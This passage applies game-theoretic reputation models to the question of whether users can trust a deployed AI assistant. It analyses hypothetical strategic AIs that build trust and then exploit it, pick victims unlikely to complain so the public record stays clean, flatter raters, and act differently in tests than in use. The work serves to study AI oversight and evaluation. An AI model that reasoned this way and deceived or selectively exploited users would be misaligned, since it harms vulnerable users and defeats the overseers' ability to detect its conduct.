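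Now suppose users expect a strategic AI to exploit them. The raters are in fact discerning, and the AI tries to build a reputation by serving users every time. It gets 70% good ratings. A committed AI with discerning raters would get the same record, but so would a strategic AI that exploits users and has easily flattered raters. Users began with odds of 1 to 99 between these two explanations, and no number of ratings can change those odds. They keep guarding against exploitation, so the AI does better by exploiting them, as they expected. This is an equilibrium however patient the AI is.

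Vong says his conclusion about correctly informed users differs from Deb and Ishii's because what users want in his model depends directly on the signal. Users who predict the signals correctly therefore also know how to respond. In Deb and Ishii's model, good conduct in one state of the world can produce the same signal as bad conduct in another, so users can predict the signals perfectly and still have no reason to rely on the long-lived player.

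Deb and Ishii find that reputation works again if the firm can take some action that helps consumers learn to read the signals, and consumers think it might be committed to taking that action regularly. The committed types they construct alternate between taking costly actions that reveal how the signals work and taking the action the firm wants to be known for. The second phase gets longer each time, but the firm keeps returning to the first. Teaching consumers only once at the start, or behaving well in the same way every day, is generally not enough.

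For an AI developer, the teaching phase might be an occasional test whose result means the same thing whether or not raters are easily flattered. The developer won't always want such a test. Deb and Ishii note that a firm can sometimes earn more by keeping consumers from learning how to read its signals.

### What the public can see of a deployed AI

In late 2026, someone deciding whether to rely on an AI assistant can consult several kinds of public evidence, which the table describes in general terms.

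| Evidence | Who produces it | What conduct it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scores) | Researchers and companies write them; developers or outside evaluators run them | Whether the model can do a task well |
| System cards (documents that describe a model and its safety tests) | The developer, sometimes with results from outside testers | How the model behaved in the tests the developer chose to run and publish |
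| Incident reports | Developers, journalists, researchers and affected users | Failures serious enough for someone to notice and trace to the AI |
| Shared transcripts | Users who choose to post them | What the AI said in particular conversations, usually striking ones |
| Ratings | Users, on app stores and comparison sites | How satisfied people were soon after an answer |

What follows applies the theory to this evidence and is inference.

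Benchmarks mostly measure ability, which an AI needs both to serve people and to exploit them skilfully. A high score rules out some bad service, but a capable assistant that steers users towards products that earn a commission could score as well as one that doesn't. System cards can be more informative, because a developer can test directly for deception or flattery. But the developer chooses the tests and gains from good results. For instance, OpenAI had no release test for flattery at the time of the 2025 GPT-4o update, so even an honest report of its tests would not have covered flattery. An AI may also behave differently in tests than in use.

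Incident reports can deter an AI from exploiting users even though they are rare. Suppose one exploited user in a thousand causes a public report, and one well-served user in ten thousand causes a mistaken one. A report is then ten times more common after exploitation, so L is 10. Even without a reputation, a patient AI could earn up to 1.89, slightly more than with ratings that are 90% accurate. To deter exploitation, each report would have to make users guard in about 1,100 later conversations, which is not many for a service that handles a million a day. This requires exploited users to notice what happened. If they don't, exploitation causes no more reports than good service does, and L falls to 1.

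Transcripts are the only evidence in the table that shows real conversations directly, but they often leave out the circumstances needed to judge whether an answer was right. People also choose which transcripts to post, so transcripts can show that a kind of conduct occurs but not how often. Ratings cover far more conversations, but they measure satisfaction, which flattery can raise while making the service worse. A new user who doesn't know how far ratings reward flattery is in the position Deb and Ishii describe.

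Combining these sources helps only if at least one of them reflects the conduct in question. Rudeness shows up in ratings and transcripts, and dangerous advice may show up in incident reports. But an assistant that recommends a slightly worse product because it pays a commission may leave no trace in any of them. Its benchmark scores don't change, the transcript looks reasonable and the user is satisfied. Unless someone tests whether commissions influence its recommendations and publishes the result, the AI's reputation gives it no reason to stop.

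## Does a good reputation last when memories are short and models are replaced?

The theorems so far measure the AI's total payoff from the first round onward, with the most weight on early rounds, so we can learn little from them about users who arrive years later. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) finds that noisy records eventually destroy a reputation. If the AI is strategic, users almost certainly find out in the end.

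### How noise wears a reputation away

A theorem by Cripps and colleagues implies that a strategic AI's reputation for always serving falls to zero with probability one in every equilibrium, if the signals meet two conditions. Every signal must be possible whatever the AI does, and a long record must be enough to reveal any fixed rate of service. The theorem also requires that a strategic AI wouldn't choose the committed type's conduct in a single encounter, and that users have only one best response to that conduct. Always serving meets both of these requirements. The paper's example uses the payoffs of the assistant game.

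The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after a very long record, users still think that either type is possible. If the two types behaved differently, users could have told them apart from the record, so they must expect even a strategic AI to serve. They therefore rely on the AI whatever the next signal is. The AI eventually realises this and exploits someone, because it gains 1 by doing so and loses almost nothing later. This contradicts the users' expectation that it would serve.

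With an exact record, a single act of exploitation reveals the AI's type and can end all trust, so fear of being found out can sustain service forever. Noise weakens that threat. Suppose 70% of signals are good after service and 30% are good after exploitation, and the AI's reputation is 99%. Even if users think a strategic AI always exploits, one bad signal lowers the AI's reputation only to 97.7%, and everyone still relies on it. But these losses add up, and an AI that exploited in every round would lower its reputation to 50% in about 14 rounds on average.

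A strategic AI that exploits fewer people can take much longer to detect. If users expect a strategic AI to exploit one person in ten, they expect 66% good ratings from it and 70% from a committed one. After about 620 ratings of a strategic AI, the odds that it is committed typically fall to a tenth of their starting value. If it exploits one person in a hundred, the same fall takes about 60,000 ratings, roughly a hundred times as many. These figures are calculated from the model and assume that exploitation affects ratings.

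The theorem also applies when the record is exact but the committed type mixes its actions. If that type serves three quarters of the time, each act of service is only a noisy sign of the type, so this reputation disappears too. A reputation for serving exactly half the time is an exception. Users are then indifferent between relying and guarding, so they can rely more often after good signals without acting against their interests. If signals are accurate enough, that reputation can last forever.

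### Why early users may fare better than late ones

This result seems to contradict the guarantee that a patient AI earns nearly its Stackelberg payoff. Mailath and Samuelson explain that the two results take their limits in a different order. The payoff theorem applies to a fixed prior and an AI patient enough to benefit from that prior, while the disappearance theorem applies to an AI with a fixed degree of patience as the game goes on. The AI's reputation eventually falls so low that the same patience no longer guarantees it a high payoff. A run of lucky signals can restore its reputation for a while, but this becomes less and less likely.

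An AI can benefit from its reputation early on and still lose it later in the same equilibrium. In their example, signals are right only two thirds of the time, which is too rarely to support any service if users know that the AI is strategic. If there is a small chance that it is committed, a sufficiently patient AI can expect a payoff of at least 1.75, measured from the start. But in one equilibrium with this high starting payoff, with probability close to one, the AI eventually exploits in every round and users always guard.

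The AI's owner may hardly mind if the reputation doesn't last. If the owner values income a year away at 80% of income today, income after the tenth year gets 11% of the total weight. People who start using the AI in the eleventh year have more reason to mind. Cripps and colleagues point out that short-run players (here, the users) may care where they come in the queue, and that a social planner would care about all of them.

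Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, show that reputations also disappear when the counterpart is long-lived and its opinion of the long-run player is private. A bank that uses an AI every day might be in this position. The AI can't see what the bank thinks of it, but if the bank acts for long enough as though it is convinced, the AI infers that it is. The AI can then tell when a lapse would do it little harm, and the earlier argument applies again.

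### When the AI may have changed

The disappearance theorem assumes that the AI's type never changes. Mailath and Samuelson contrast this with restaurants, where people who have a bad meal at a place they like may conclude that something has changed, perhaps the chef. If the AI's type can change, users can never be completely sure of it, so a strategic AI always has some reason to show that it is still good.

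In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson study a long-run player that may be replaced at random without its opponents noticing. They find lower bounds on its payoff both at the start and after any history that can occur. If the player is patient enough, replacement is rare enough and the opponents consider enough types possible, both bounds approach the Stackelberg payoff. This holds in particular when the players meet very often.

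The counting argument from the 1989 theorem shows why this works in the assistant game with an exact record. Let ρ be the chance that the AI's type is redrawn between rounds, and μ₀ the chance that a redraw produces the committed type. Even in the round after the AI exploits someone, its reputation is at least ρμ₀, because its type may have been redrawn as the committed one.

Now suppose the AI serves in every round from that point on. Its reputation at least doubles whenever a user guards, as before. But in every round it also loses up to a fraction ρ, because a committed AI may have changed into a strategic one. Over n rounds, users can therefore guard at most

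log₂(1/(ρμ₀)) + n × log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

times. Each of those rounds costs the AI 2, so its payoff falls short of the full 2 by at most

2 × [(1 − δ) × log₂(1/(ρμ₀)) + log₂(1/(1 − ρ))].

The first term is what the AI loses by having to rebuild a reputation from almost nothing. This loss is small for a patient AI because it grows only logarithmically as redraws become rarer. The second term is what the AI loses by having to keep proving that nothing has changed.

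The table shows the payoff this guarantees after any history when the prior is 1%. The owner again values income a year from now at 80% of income today, and keeps earning from the AI after its type changes.

| Average time between redraws | Record updated daily | Record updated monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Six months | 1.97 | 1.13 |
| One month | 1.89 | none |

When the record is updated daily and the AI's type is redrawn every six months, users guard at most 14 times while the AI rebuilds its reputation, and then about once every four months. If the type were never redrawn, one recorded act of exploitation would permanently reduce the AI's reputation to zero. A small chance of change therefore gives the AI a reason to rebuild its reputation after bad conduct. But if its type changes as often as the record is updated, users can learn nothing from past conduct about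 the AI they now face.

### Reputations that the AI builds and spends

An AI can earn a high payoff and still stop serving users. Mailath and Samuelson adapt a 2006 model by Christopher Phelan to the assistant game's payoffs, where the record is exact and the AI's type can change. In the equilibrium they construct, users think service and exploitation are equally likely until the AI's reputation passes one half. Once it does, a strategic AI is certain to exploit them.

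Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of being redrawn after each round, and one redraw in five produces a committed AI. After an act of exploitation, the AI's reputation is 1%. If it serves in each of the next five rounds, its reputation rises to 2.9%, 6.5%, 13%, 26% and 51%. A strategic AI has only about a 1.5% chance of getting through all five rounds without exploiting anyone. At δ = 0.98 it still averages about 1.93 over its lifetime, close to what it would earn by always serving. Most users face a 50% chance of exploitation and expect 1.5, half what they would get from reliable service.

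Forgetful users can produce similar cycles even if the AI's type never changes. In a simple case of Qingmin Liu's 2011 model, which Mailath and Samuelson also work through, each user sees only what the AI did in the previous round. If it exploited, she knows it is strategic and expects it to serve half the time, so she sometimes relies on it. If it served, she always relies on it, and a strategic AI exploits her. This case requires the prior probability that the AI is committed to be at least one half, but Liu's general model doesn't.

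In this equilibrium, a strategic AI serves in only a third of rounds. At δ = 0.98 it earns about 1.98, while its users average 1, no more than they would get if it always exploited and they always guarded. Users keep trusting it because they can't tell whether the latest good deed came from a committed AI or from a strategic one about to exploit them.

Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz allow longer memories by letting each user see the exact sequence of the last K rounds. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria of this model in which the long-run player exploits its reputation as soon as the last K rounds are all good. It then needs another K good rounds in a row before it can do so again. If K is large enough, a very patient player can earn nearly its Stackelberg payoff from any point in the cycle.

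Users who see the full record can also be fooled if they read it too simply. In a 2012 model by Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson, short-run players assume that even a strategic player behaves the same way on average in every round, so only the totals of good and bad conduct affect their opinion. In the assistant game, a patient AI would build up enough good conduct to win users' reliance, then exploit them as often as it could without losing it. It would earn close to 2.5, and users would never learn its type. Someone who judges an assistant only by its average rating makes much the same mistake.

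Hiding information can sometimes be a better way to keep a reputation alive. Mailath and Samuelson report a 2011 result by Mehmet Ekmekci about a ratings agency that sees all the signals but shows customers only its latest rating, so they never learn enough to identify the firm's type. The agency can punish the firm with low ratings, and in one equilibrium the firm exerts high effort except during rare periods of punishment.

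### When a shorter memory protects users

In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2024), the short-run players (here, users) see how often the long-run player took each action in the last K rounds, but they don't know the order of those actions or how long the game has been going on. If the long-run player gives up less by serving when users rely than when they guard, a patient long-run player can secure nearly its commitment payoff whenever K is at least 1. But users are sure of nearly the best possible treatment only if K is below a cutoff.

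The cost condition prevents the cycles described above. In the assistant game, serving lowers the AI's payoff by 1 whether the user relies or guards, so the theorem doesn't quite apply. Suppose instead that exploiting a user who guards gives the AI 1.2 rather than 1. Serving then means giving up 1.2 when she guards, but still only 1 when she relies. If the AI is willing to give up 1.2 to restore a clean record, it must also be willing to give up 1 to keep one, so it has no reason to damage its reputation and later rebuild it. With a one-round memory, a patient AI with these payoffs serves in almost every round that matters to its total payoff.

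A longer memory lets more users see each act of exploitation, but it can also give them less reason to respond. Suppose users see the last ten rounds (K = 10) and expect a strategic AI to exploit once every ten rounds. A user who sees one bad round knows that the AI is strategic but not when it will next exploit someone, so she puts her own risk at about 10%. She still relies on the AI, because the chance of service is well above one half. Since nobody punishes the AI for a single bad round, it does better by exploiting once every ten rounds, as users expected, than by always serving.

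The cutoff for K is the smallest value at which users would still rely on an AI that exploits them once every K rounds. Pei writes it as 1/(1 − x), rounded up, where x is the lowest chance of service at which users will rely on the AI.

| Chance of service users need before relying | Memories that ensure good treatment |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 round |
| 75% | Up to 3 rounds |
| 90% | Up to 9 rounds |
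| 99% | Up to 99 rounds |

Cautious users can therefore have longer memories without losing this protection. If K is at or above the cutoff, in some equilibria the AI exploits users as often as they will tolerate. If users need only a 50% chance of service, the AI can exploit them in half the rounds.

Real records often cover far more than a few encounters. An earlier version of *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) mentions eBay's counts of ratings from the last six months and Better Business Bureau rankings based on 36 months of performance. Under the theory, a popular seller with thousands of sales in such a period could get away with some bad ones.

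A short memory helps only if users can easily see recent conduct. In Pei's main model, each user sees accurate totals for the last K rounds, although Pei finds that his results still hold with a little noise. If K is large, showing users the exact order of events can make outcomes worse, because it allows equilibria in which both sides do badly.

The cost condition may also fail where exploitation is most tempting. Suppose an AI earns a commission when users follow its advice to buy a product. Serving then costs the AI more when users rely, because it gives up a commission it would have earned. Pei's guarantee no longer applies, and the AI may again gain by building trust and then exploiting it. The condition is more plausible when users who guard withhold details the AI needs, so that a good answer takes more work. Both examples are inferences from the model, and which is more common is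 an empirical question.

### New versions under an old name

The most obvious way for an AI service's type to change is for the developer to release a new version of the model. The weights that committed the old version to serving people are gone, and the new ones may produce different conduct. If the developer keeps the product name, the new version also inherits the old one's record. The discussion below applies the theory to such updates and is inference except where it reports an event or a formal model.

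Suppose an assistant has a reputation of 90%. Users think that each update has a 30% chance of redrawing its type, and that one redraw in five produces a committed AI. After an update, its reputation is

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.69.

If users learn nothing new, a second update lowers this to 54% and a third to 44%. Users who expect a strategic AI to exploit them would then stop relying on the AI, even though nobody had reported bad conduct. So a long record is worth less if most of it belongs to earlier versions, and a sensible user gives recent evidence more weight.

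Users may not make this adjustment if they don't know that anything has changed. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 changed the model's conduct but not its name. Someone who had used GPT-4o for months had good evidence about the old version but not about its replacement. OpenAI said the change was a mistake, so the episode doesn't show that a developer used the name to exploit people.

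A developer can also choose which names to keep. Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-driven industry dynamics*, model a competitive market in which customers can't see when a firm has been replaced. Firms that have done badly leave, and some come back under new names. In the steady state, a newcomer's reputation equals the lowest among the firms still active. If an unknown assistant starts with a reputation of 20%, a developer whose product has fallen to 10% gains by renaming it, as long as customers don't recognise the company behind it. A developer at 60% keeps the name, so the next version inherits its reputation. Being able to rename a product therefore limits how much a developer can lose by treating users badly.

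It also matters who decides when to replace the long-run player. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study elections in which voters see how an incumbent performs and then decide whether to replace him. Users of an AI can leave the service, but the developer usually decides when to retire a version. The developer may replace a version that served users well because a new one is cheaper to run, so good conduct doesn't necessarily keep a model in use.

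This matters especially if the long-run player is the AI system, with its own goals, rather than the developer. If the system doesn't care what its successors achieve, the chance of replacement makes it less patient. Suppose the public record updates monthly and the system would have a δ of 0.98 without replacement, but has a one-in-six chance of being replaced each month. Its effective δ is then about 0.82. With a prior of 1%, the 1989 theorem guarantees it a payoff of only about 0.6 for always serving, less than the 1 it can get by exploiting. A developer with the same monthly record could count on 1.13 even if every replacement redrew the AI's type, because it still benefits from users' trust after the old version is gone.

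## What changes when each user sees only their own conversations?

In the cases so far, every user could see something of how the AI treated other people, even if only an average rating or the last few rounds. But most people who talk to an assistant see little beyond their own conversations. In the extreme case, users learn nothing about anyone else's dealings with the AI.

When each user sees only their own conversations, the AI loses nothing with other users by exploiting one of them. More generally, Ely and colleagues call an action enforceable only if no other action earns the long-run player more today while producing the same signals. If someone uses the AI once and tells nobody, exploiting her leaves the same public record as serving her and earns the AI 3 instead of 2 if she relies on it. Patience doesn't change this comparison, because later users will behave the same way in either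 case. The outcome is therefore the same as in a single encounter, and each side gets 1.

A returning user sees only her own record, so the AI plays a separate reputation game with her. The weight on the next round is the AI's discount factor between her conversations multiplied by the chance that she returns. If she can see whether the AI served her, the 1989 argument still applies, and with a prior of 1% she will guard in at most six conversations. The table shows the resulting guarantee for an owner who values income a year away at 80% of income today. The figures for how often people leave are invented.

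| User | Chance she leaves before the next conversation | Weight on the next conversation | AI's guarantee for always serving her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1% | 0.99 | 1.88 |
| Weekly | 3% | 0.97 | 1.62 |
| Monthly | 10% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Yearly | 30% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The AI can always get 1 by exploiting, so the theorem gives it no reason to serve the users in the last two rows. With a public record, six rounds of doubt were enough for all users together. With private histories, each new user starts again from 1%, so a million new users could guard six million times in total. The AI can also have an excellent reputation with one user and none with another. If it exploits one of them, only that user learns that it isn't committed to serving everyone.

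Even a daily user gets this protection only if she notices what happened to her. If she gets bad pension advice, she may not find out for twenty years.

### When word gets out

Real histories are rarely quite private. People post screenshots, complain to regulators and talk to their friends. Suppose that exploiting a particular user earns the AI an extra g, that the public finds out with probability q, and that the AI then loses L in future payoffs. Exploiting her changes the AI's expected total by g − qL, so a strategic AI exploits her if

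g > qL

and serves her if g is smaller than qL. This is a derivation from the model, and it considers one user at a time while the AI's treatment of everyone else stays the same.

In the assistant game, g is 1. If a report makes users guard, the AI's payoff drops from 2 to 1 in each conversation affected, so L is roughly the number of those conversations. If a typical report affects a thousand of them, exploitation pays when the chance of exposure is below one in a thousand. (Well-served users sometimes complain too, so q is strictly the amount by which exploitation raises the chance of a damaging report.)

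Outside the example, both g and q differ from person to person. The table uses invented numbers and sets L at 1,000.

| User | Extra gain | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist testing the assistant | 1 | 1 in 2 | 500 | Serve |
| Careful shopper choosing a phone contract | 2 | 1 in 100 | 10 | Serve |
| Shopper who never checks, same question | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | Exploit |
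| Widower investing a pension | 50 | 1 in 200 | 5 | Exploit |

The AI exploits everyone for whom g/q is above L. This selective exploitation only requires the AI to estimate how much it stands to gain from each person and how likely that person is to find out and be heard. It can happen without malice towards any group.

It also distorts the public record, because the people most likely to publish something are the ones the AI treats best. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, and one well-served user in ten thousand makes a mistaken complaint. If the AI serves everyone well, it gets 100 complaints a day. Now suppose it exploits 20,000 people a day. If it picks them at random and one in a thousand complains, there are 20 true complaints and 98 mistaken ones, and the rise from 100 to 118 should be visible within a few weeks. If it instead picks them from a group in which only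 one in ten thousand complains, there are 2 true complaints and still 98 mistaken ones, so the total is the same as if it had served everyone well.

L also varies because it depends on what the public learns. If people learn that an assistant misleads users who never check its answers, a careful user has little reason to change her behaviour. She may be angry, but her own risk is the same as before. A report that describes the victims more precisely gives fewer other people a reason to be on guard.

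### Linked and separate encounters

A developer has some control over how much users learn about each other's experiences. It can publish complaint figures or keep them confidential, and it can settle disputes on condition that the customer stays silent. Whether the developer gains from letting users learn more depends on the game.

*Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1987) studies an incumbent who competes with several entrants. Each entrant competes only with the incumbent but sees what happens in every contest. When the incumbent meets the entrants one after another, its reputation can dominate play as their number grows. Fudenberg and Kreps identify conditions under which the same happens when it meets them all at once, which is closer to the position of an AI with many open conversations. In other cases, adding simultaneous entrants has a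 dramatically different effect.

Fudenberg and Kreps compare linked contests, in which entrants can see one another's contests, with "informationally isolated" ones, in which each entrant sees only its own. Whether the contests are played in sequence or at the same time, the incumbent may not prefer the linked version, even when its reputation dominates play there. Ely and colleagues report that Fudenberg and Kreps consider this comparison a better measure of what reputation is worth than the usual one, which is the effect of making opponents unsure of the long-run player's type. Their comparison keeps that uncertainty the same and changes only what opponents can see.

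By that measure, reputation is valuable to the AI in the assistant game. If each user comes only once, the AI earns 1 from each separate encounter, while an exact public record guarantees a patient AI nearly 2. Its users also gain if it actually serves them. In the chain store game, linking the encounters helps the monopolist and hurts the competitors.

Linking can hurt the long-run player when its opponents may be stubborn too. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player who bargains with two others at the same time. In each dispute, both sides wait for the other to concede, and the one that concedes gets the smaller share. Any player may be a type that never concedes, and the central player's type is the same in both disputes. Everyone sees every concession, so if the central player gives in once, both opponents learn that it is flexible.

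Suppose each dispute is worth 1, with 0.7 for the side that holds out and 0.3 for the side that concedes. The central player has a 10% chance of being stubborn, one opponent has a 20% chance and the other 5%. If the disputes are separate, the side with the weaker reputation concedes immediately with probability 1 minus the smaller chance divided by the larger, which is one half in both disputes. After that, a flexible player expects no more than it would get by conceding. The central player expects 0.3 from the stronger opponent and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 from the weaker one, or 0.8 in total. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that it gets strictly less if the disputes are linked, because its reputation lies between those of its opponents. It can still get 0.6 by conceding to both immediately.

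In their model, linking the disputes never makes the central player better off. It may help the weakest opponent and hurt the strongest, but never the reverse. Hiding the terms of a deal doesn't remove the problem, because a second opponent who sees only that the first dispute has ended, without knowing who gave way, still thinks it more likely that the central player is flexible. This can force an immediate concession.

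The same pattern appears when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) considers an informed player who faces two uninformed ones, each of whom could learn something about its own game by watching the other game. The informed player gets the sum of the two games' separate values if there are no such spillovers, but at most that sum if there are.

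A developer that wants people to trust its service may gain by publishing the service's record, while one that uses an AI to settle claims may prefer to keep each claimant from learning about the others. This is an inference from models of bargaining and market entry. A company with both kinds of business would have reason to be open about one and secretive about the other.

### An average protects the average user

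Many people choose an assistant because others use it, without seeing how it treated any of them. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) examines this kind of evidence. In one version, each short-run player sees what earlier ones chose and gets a private, noisy signal of the long-run player's current action. When the long-run player has two actions and its Stackelberg payoff is above its worst equilibrium payoff, it can secure the Stackelberg payoff only if those signals are unboundedly informative, meaning that a short-run player occasionally gets one that is close to conclusive.

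Suppose users think there is a 1% chance that the AI is committed to serving them, and expect a strategic AI to exploit them. Each user gets a hint about which kind of AI it is, and the hint is right 70% of the time. A favourable hint raises her estimate only to 2.3%, so she guards against exploitation whichever hint she gets, and the next user learns nothing from seeing her do so. This can continue forever. If a few users got hints strong enough to raise their estimate from 1% to above 50%, they would rely on the AI, and others could infer that they had seen something convincing.

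Averages tell people more than popularity does, but they answer a different question from the one an exploited user needs to ask. Suppose that the AI in the assistant game exploits 2% of its users and serves the rest, and that everyone knows this. A user who doesn't know which group she is in expects

0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 0 = 2.94

from relying and

0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.98

from guarding. She relies, and so does everyone else. The 2% then get 0, where guarding would have given them 1. Nobody has misjudged the odds, and more publicity about the 2% would change nothing unless it told people who was in that group. In terms of the leakage rule, L is zero here even if exposure is certain.

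With the payoffs in the table, exploiting 2% of users raises the AI's average only from 2 to 2.02. But if the AI can choose the 2% from whom exploitation earns an extra 50 instead of an extra 1, its average rises to 3. It would earn the same average in the original game by exploiting everyone while they all relied on it, which users would never tolerate. An average of 3 exceeds the earlier limit of 2.5 because that limit assumed every user was worth the same to the AI.

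An AI that exploited people at random in 2% of conversations would have the same average record as one that always exploited the same 2% of people. Under random exploitation, someone who used the AI a hundred times would expect about two bad encounters and an average payoff of 2.94. Under selective exploitation, 98 people in a hundred get 3 every time, while the other two get 0 every time they rely on the AI.

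Those two could learn from their own experience, but the better an AI treats people in general, the longer its victims will reasonably put their own experience down to bad luck. Suppose one of them knows that the AI exploits 2% of users, and after each conversation she gets a sign of how it treated her that is right 70% of the time. She starts with odds of 1 to 49 that she is in the exploited group. Each bad sign multiplies those odds by 7/3 and each good one divides them by 7/3, so she needs five more bad signs than good ones before she guards. That takes 12 or 13 conversations on average. If the AI exploits only one user in a thousand, it takes her about 22.

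Breaking the average down by group helps if the groups match the AI's rule closely enough. If all the exploited users belong to a recognisable group that makes up 3% of all users, the AI is exploiting two thirds of that group, and its members will guard once they see the figures. If the group makes up 10%, the AI is exploiting a fifth of it, and its members will still rely. Users tolerate less exploitation when it does more damage. In the earlier variant, where a user who relies on an exploiting AI gets −8, users rely only if the chance of exploitation is below 10%, so members of the larger group would guard too.

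### Different rules, same record

An average leaves out who received which treatment. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies the consequences of a similar gap. In each round of its model, the long-run player privately observes a signal about the circumstances and then acts. Later short-run players see all of its past actions but none of the circumstances. They can learn how often it takes each action, but many different rules for matching actions to circumstances produce the same frequencies.

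Their main example is a deterrence game. An opponent either attacks or stays peaceful. The long-run player sees a signal of the opponent's action, which is correct with probability p, and then fights or accommodates. The long-run player's payoff depends on the signal and its response, with parameters x and y between 0 and 1.

| | Signal of peace | Signal of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodate | 1 | y |
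| Fight | x | 0 |

The long-run player does better by accommodating after either signal. The opponent's payoffs in the model could be, for example, 1 for peace met with accommodation, −1 for peace met with a fight, 2 for an attack met with accommodation and 0 for an attack met with a fight. If the long-run player responds the same way to attack and peace, the opponent gains 1 by attacking, so the long-run player can deter it only by responding differently. Thomas Schelling made this point about threats in a 1966 passage that Luo and Wolitzky quote. A threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes he won't be shot if he stops.

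Set p at 0.95 and y at 0.3. If the long-run player is known to fight after signals of attack and accommodate after signals of peace, a peaceful opponent expects 0.9 and an attacker 0.1, so opponents stay peaceful. The long-run player then earns 1 in the 95% of rounds when its signal is right, and 0 when it mistakes peace for an attack, for an average of 0.95. If it never fights, everyone attacks, and it earns

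0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335.

The long-run player has difficulty proving that it follows the deterrent rule. Suppose opponents believe that it fights 95% of the time whatever they do. They attack, because staying peaceful wouldn't spare them. A player that follows the deterrent rule then fights in 95% of rounds, as they expected, so they never learn from its record that they were wrong. Attacking is therefore a confirmed best response to the deterrent rule, in the sense used earlier for uninformative ratings. The 1992 theorem guarantees the long-run player only 0.05 for following the rule, which is less than it gets by never fighting.

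Luo and Wolitzky get past this by asking which rule a strategic player would use to produce a given record. Fighting after a signal of attack costs it y, or 0.3, because it could have accommodated. Fighting after a signal of peace costs it 1 − x. If x is 0.5, that cost is 0.5, so a player that is going to fight a certain number of times will save its fights for attackers. Opponents who know its payoffs can work this out, and a record of frequent fighting becomes evidence of the deterrent rule. A patient long-run player then secures about 0.95 in every equilibrium, as long as there is some chance that it is committed to that rule. (This assumes that opponents don't consider other commitment types with a similar record.)

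If x is 0.8, fighting a peaceful opponent lowers the long-lived player's payoff by only 0.2. A strategic player with the same record would rather fight peaceful opponents and leave attackers alone, which gives opponents more reason to attack. At any given level of patience, its payoff falls to about 0.335 as the prior probability of commitment shrinks to zero. The public record is the same in both cases. The dividing line between them is x + y = 1, because the deterrent rule earns 1 + 0 from one signal of each kind, and the reverse rule earns x + y.

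### When incentives fill the gap in the record

The general condition behind this example is that the rule is *confound-defeating*. This means that it earns the long-run player strictly more than any other rule that would leave the same record, whenever short-run players respond in a way the record could justify. Switching to another rule with the same record would lower the long-run player's payoff today and gain it nothing later, since nobody could see the difference.

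The test comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to move material from several sources to several destinations at the lowest cost. Here the sources are circumstances and the destinations are actions. Chance fixes how often each circumstance occurs, and the record the player wants to leave fixes how often each action occurs. The player can still choose which actions to pair with which circumstances. A rule is confound-defeating if its pairing is the only one that maximises the player's payoff given those frequencies.

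One can check this by exchanging actions among some of the cases the rule handles and comparing the player's total payoff before and after. The rule passes if every exchange that changes the pairing of cases and actions lowers that total. The deterrence game has only one such exchange, and the rule passes if x + y is below 1.

The check is simpler still if the payoffs are supermodular, meaning that circumstances and actions can each be ordered so that raising the action always gains more in higher circumstances. For example, a higher dose of a drug might help sicker patients more. With such payoffs, a rule is confound-defeating exactly when it is monotone, meaning that higher circumstances never lead to a lower action.

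Luo and Wolitzky prove that a patient long-run player secures the payoff from committing to any confound-defeating rule if two conditions hold. Short-run players must assign some probability to a type that follows the rule, and they must be able to tell that type from other commitment types by its record. The proof assumes that the player follows the rule in every round.

- Short-run players learn to predict the frequency of its actions. The expected number of rounds in which they are off by more than η is less than −2 log μ₀/η², where μ₀ is the prior probability of the committed type. With a prior of 1% and an error of ten percentage points, this is about 920 rounds.
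- They then reason that a strategic player with this record would be following nearly the same rule, because any other rule with the same record would earn it less.
- The record also rules out the other commitment types. Whoever is left follows the rule or something close to it, so short-run players respond accordingly.

A partial converse matters more for selective exploitation. In any equilibrium, after any record that a strategic player might produce, it must pair actions with circumstances so that no unseen exchange of actions between circumstances could raise its payoff. If short-run players are nearly sure that it is strategic, its payoff therefore can't be much higher than the best it could get by committing to such a pairing. (For this step, Luo and Wolitzky assume that the best pairing doesn't depend on what the short-run player does at the same moment.) The AI would thus choose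 which users to treat in a given way according to its own payoffs, even where the public record can constrain how often it does so.

Their second example is closer to a service. A chef learns whether the day's fish is good, then decides whether to cook it carefully. Diners see how often he cooks carefully but never learn whether the fish was good, and they want to come only if good fish gets careful cooking. If careful cooking takes more effort with bad fish, he saves it for the good fish, and a patient chef secures his best commitment payoff of 1.5 per round. If it takes less effort with bad fish, he cooks the bad fish carefully instead. Diners who think he is almost certainly strategic then stay away, and he gets about 0.

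The result is also relevant to the honest mechanic, whose record stops growing once motorists stay away. Luo and Wolitzky point out that if a few motorists always had to use him, a patient mechanic could secure his commitment payoff, as long as motorists thought he might be a committed honest type and could tell that type apart from the others.

Other commitment types are a more serious obstacle in the deterrence game. Suppose opponents also consider a type that fights in 5% of rounds regardless of its signal. While opponents are peaceful, the deterrent type also fights in 5% of rounds, because its signal is wrong that often. With the opponent's payoffs given above, opponents stay peaceful only if the deterrent type gets more than 5/9 of the probability they assign to these two types. If its share starts at 90%, the guarantee for a patient player falls from 0.95 to about 0.75. If its share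 starts at 60%, the guarantee falls to 0.14, which is useless.

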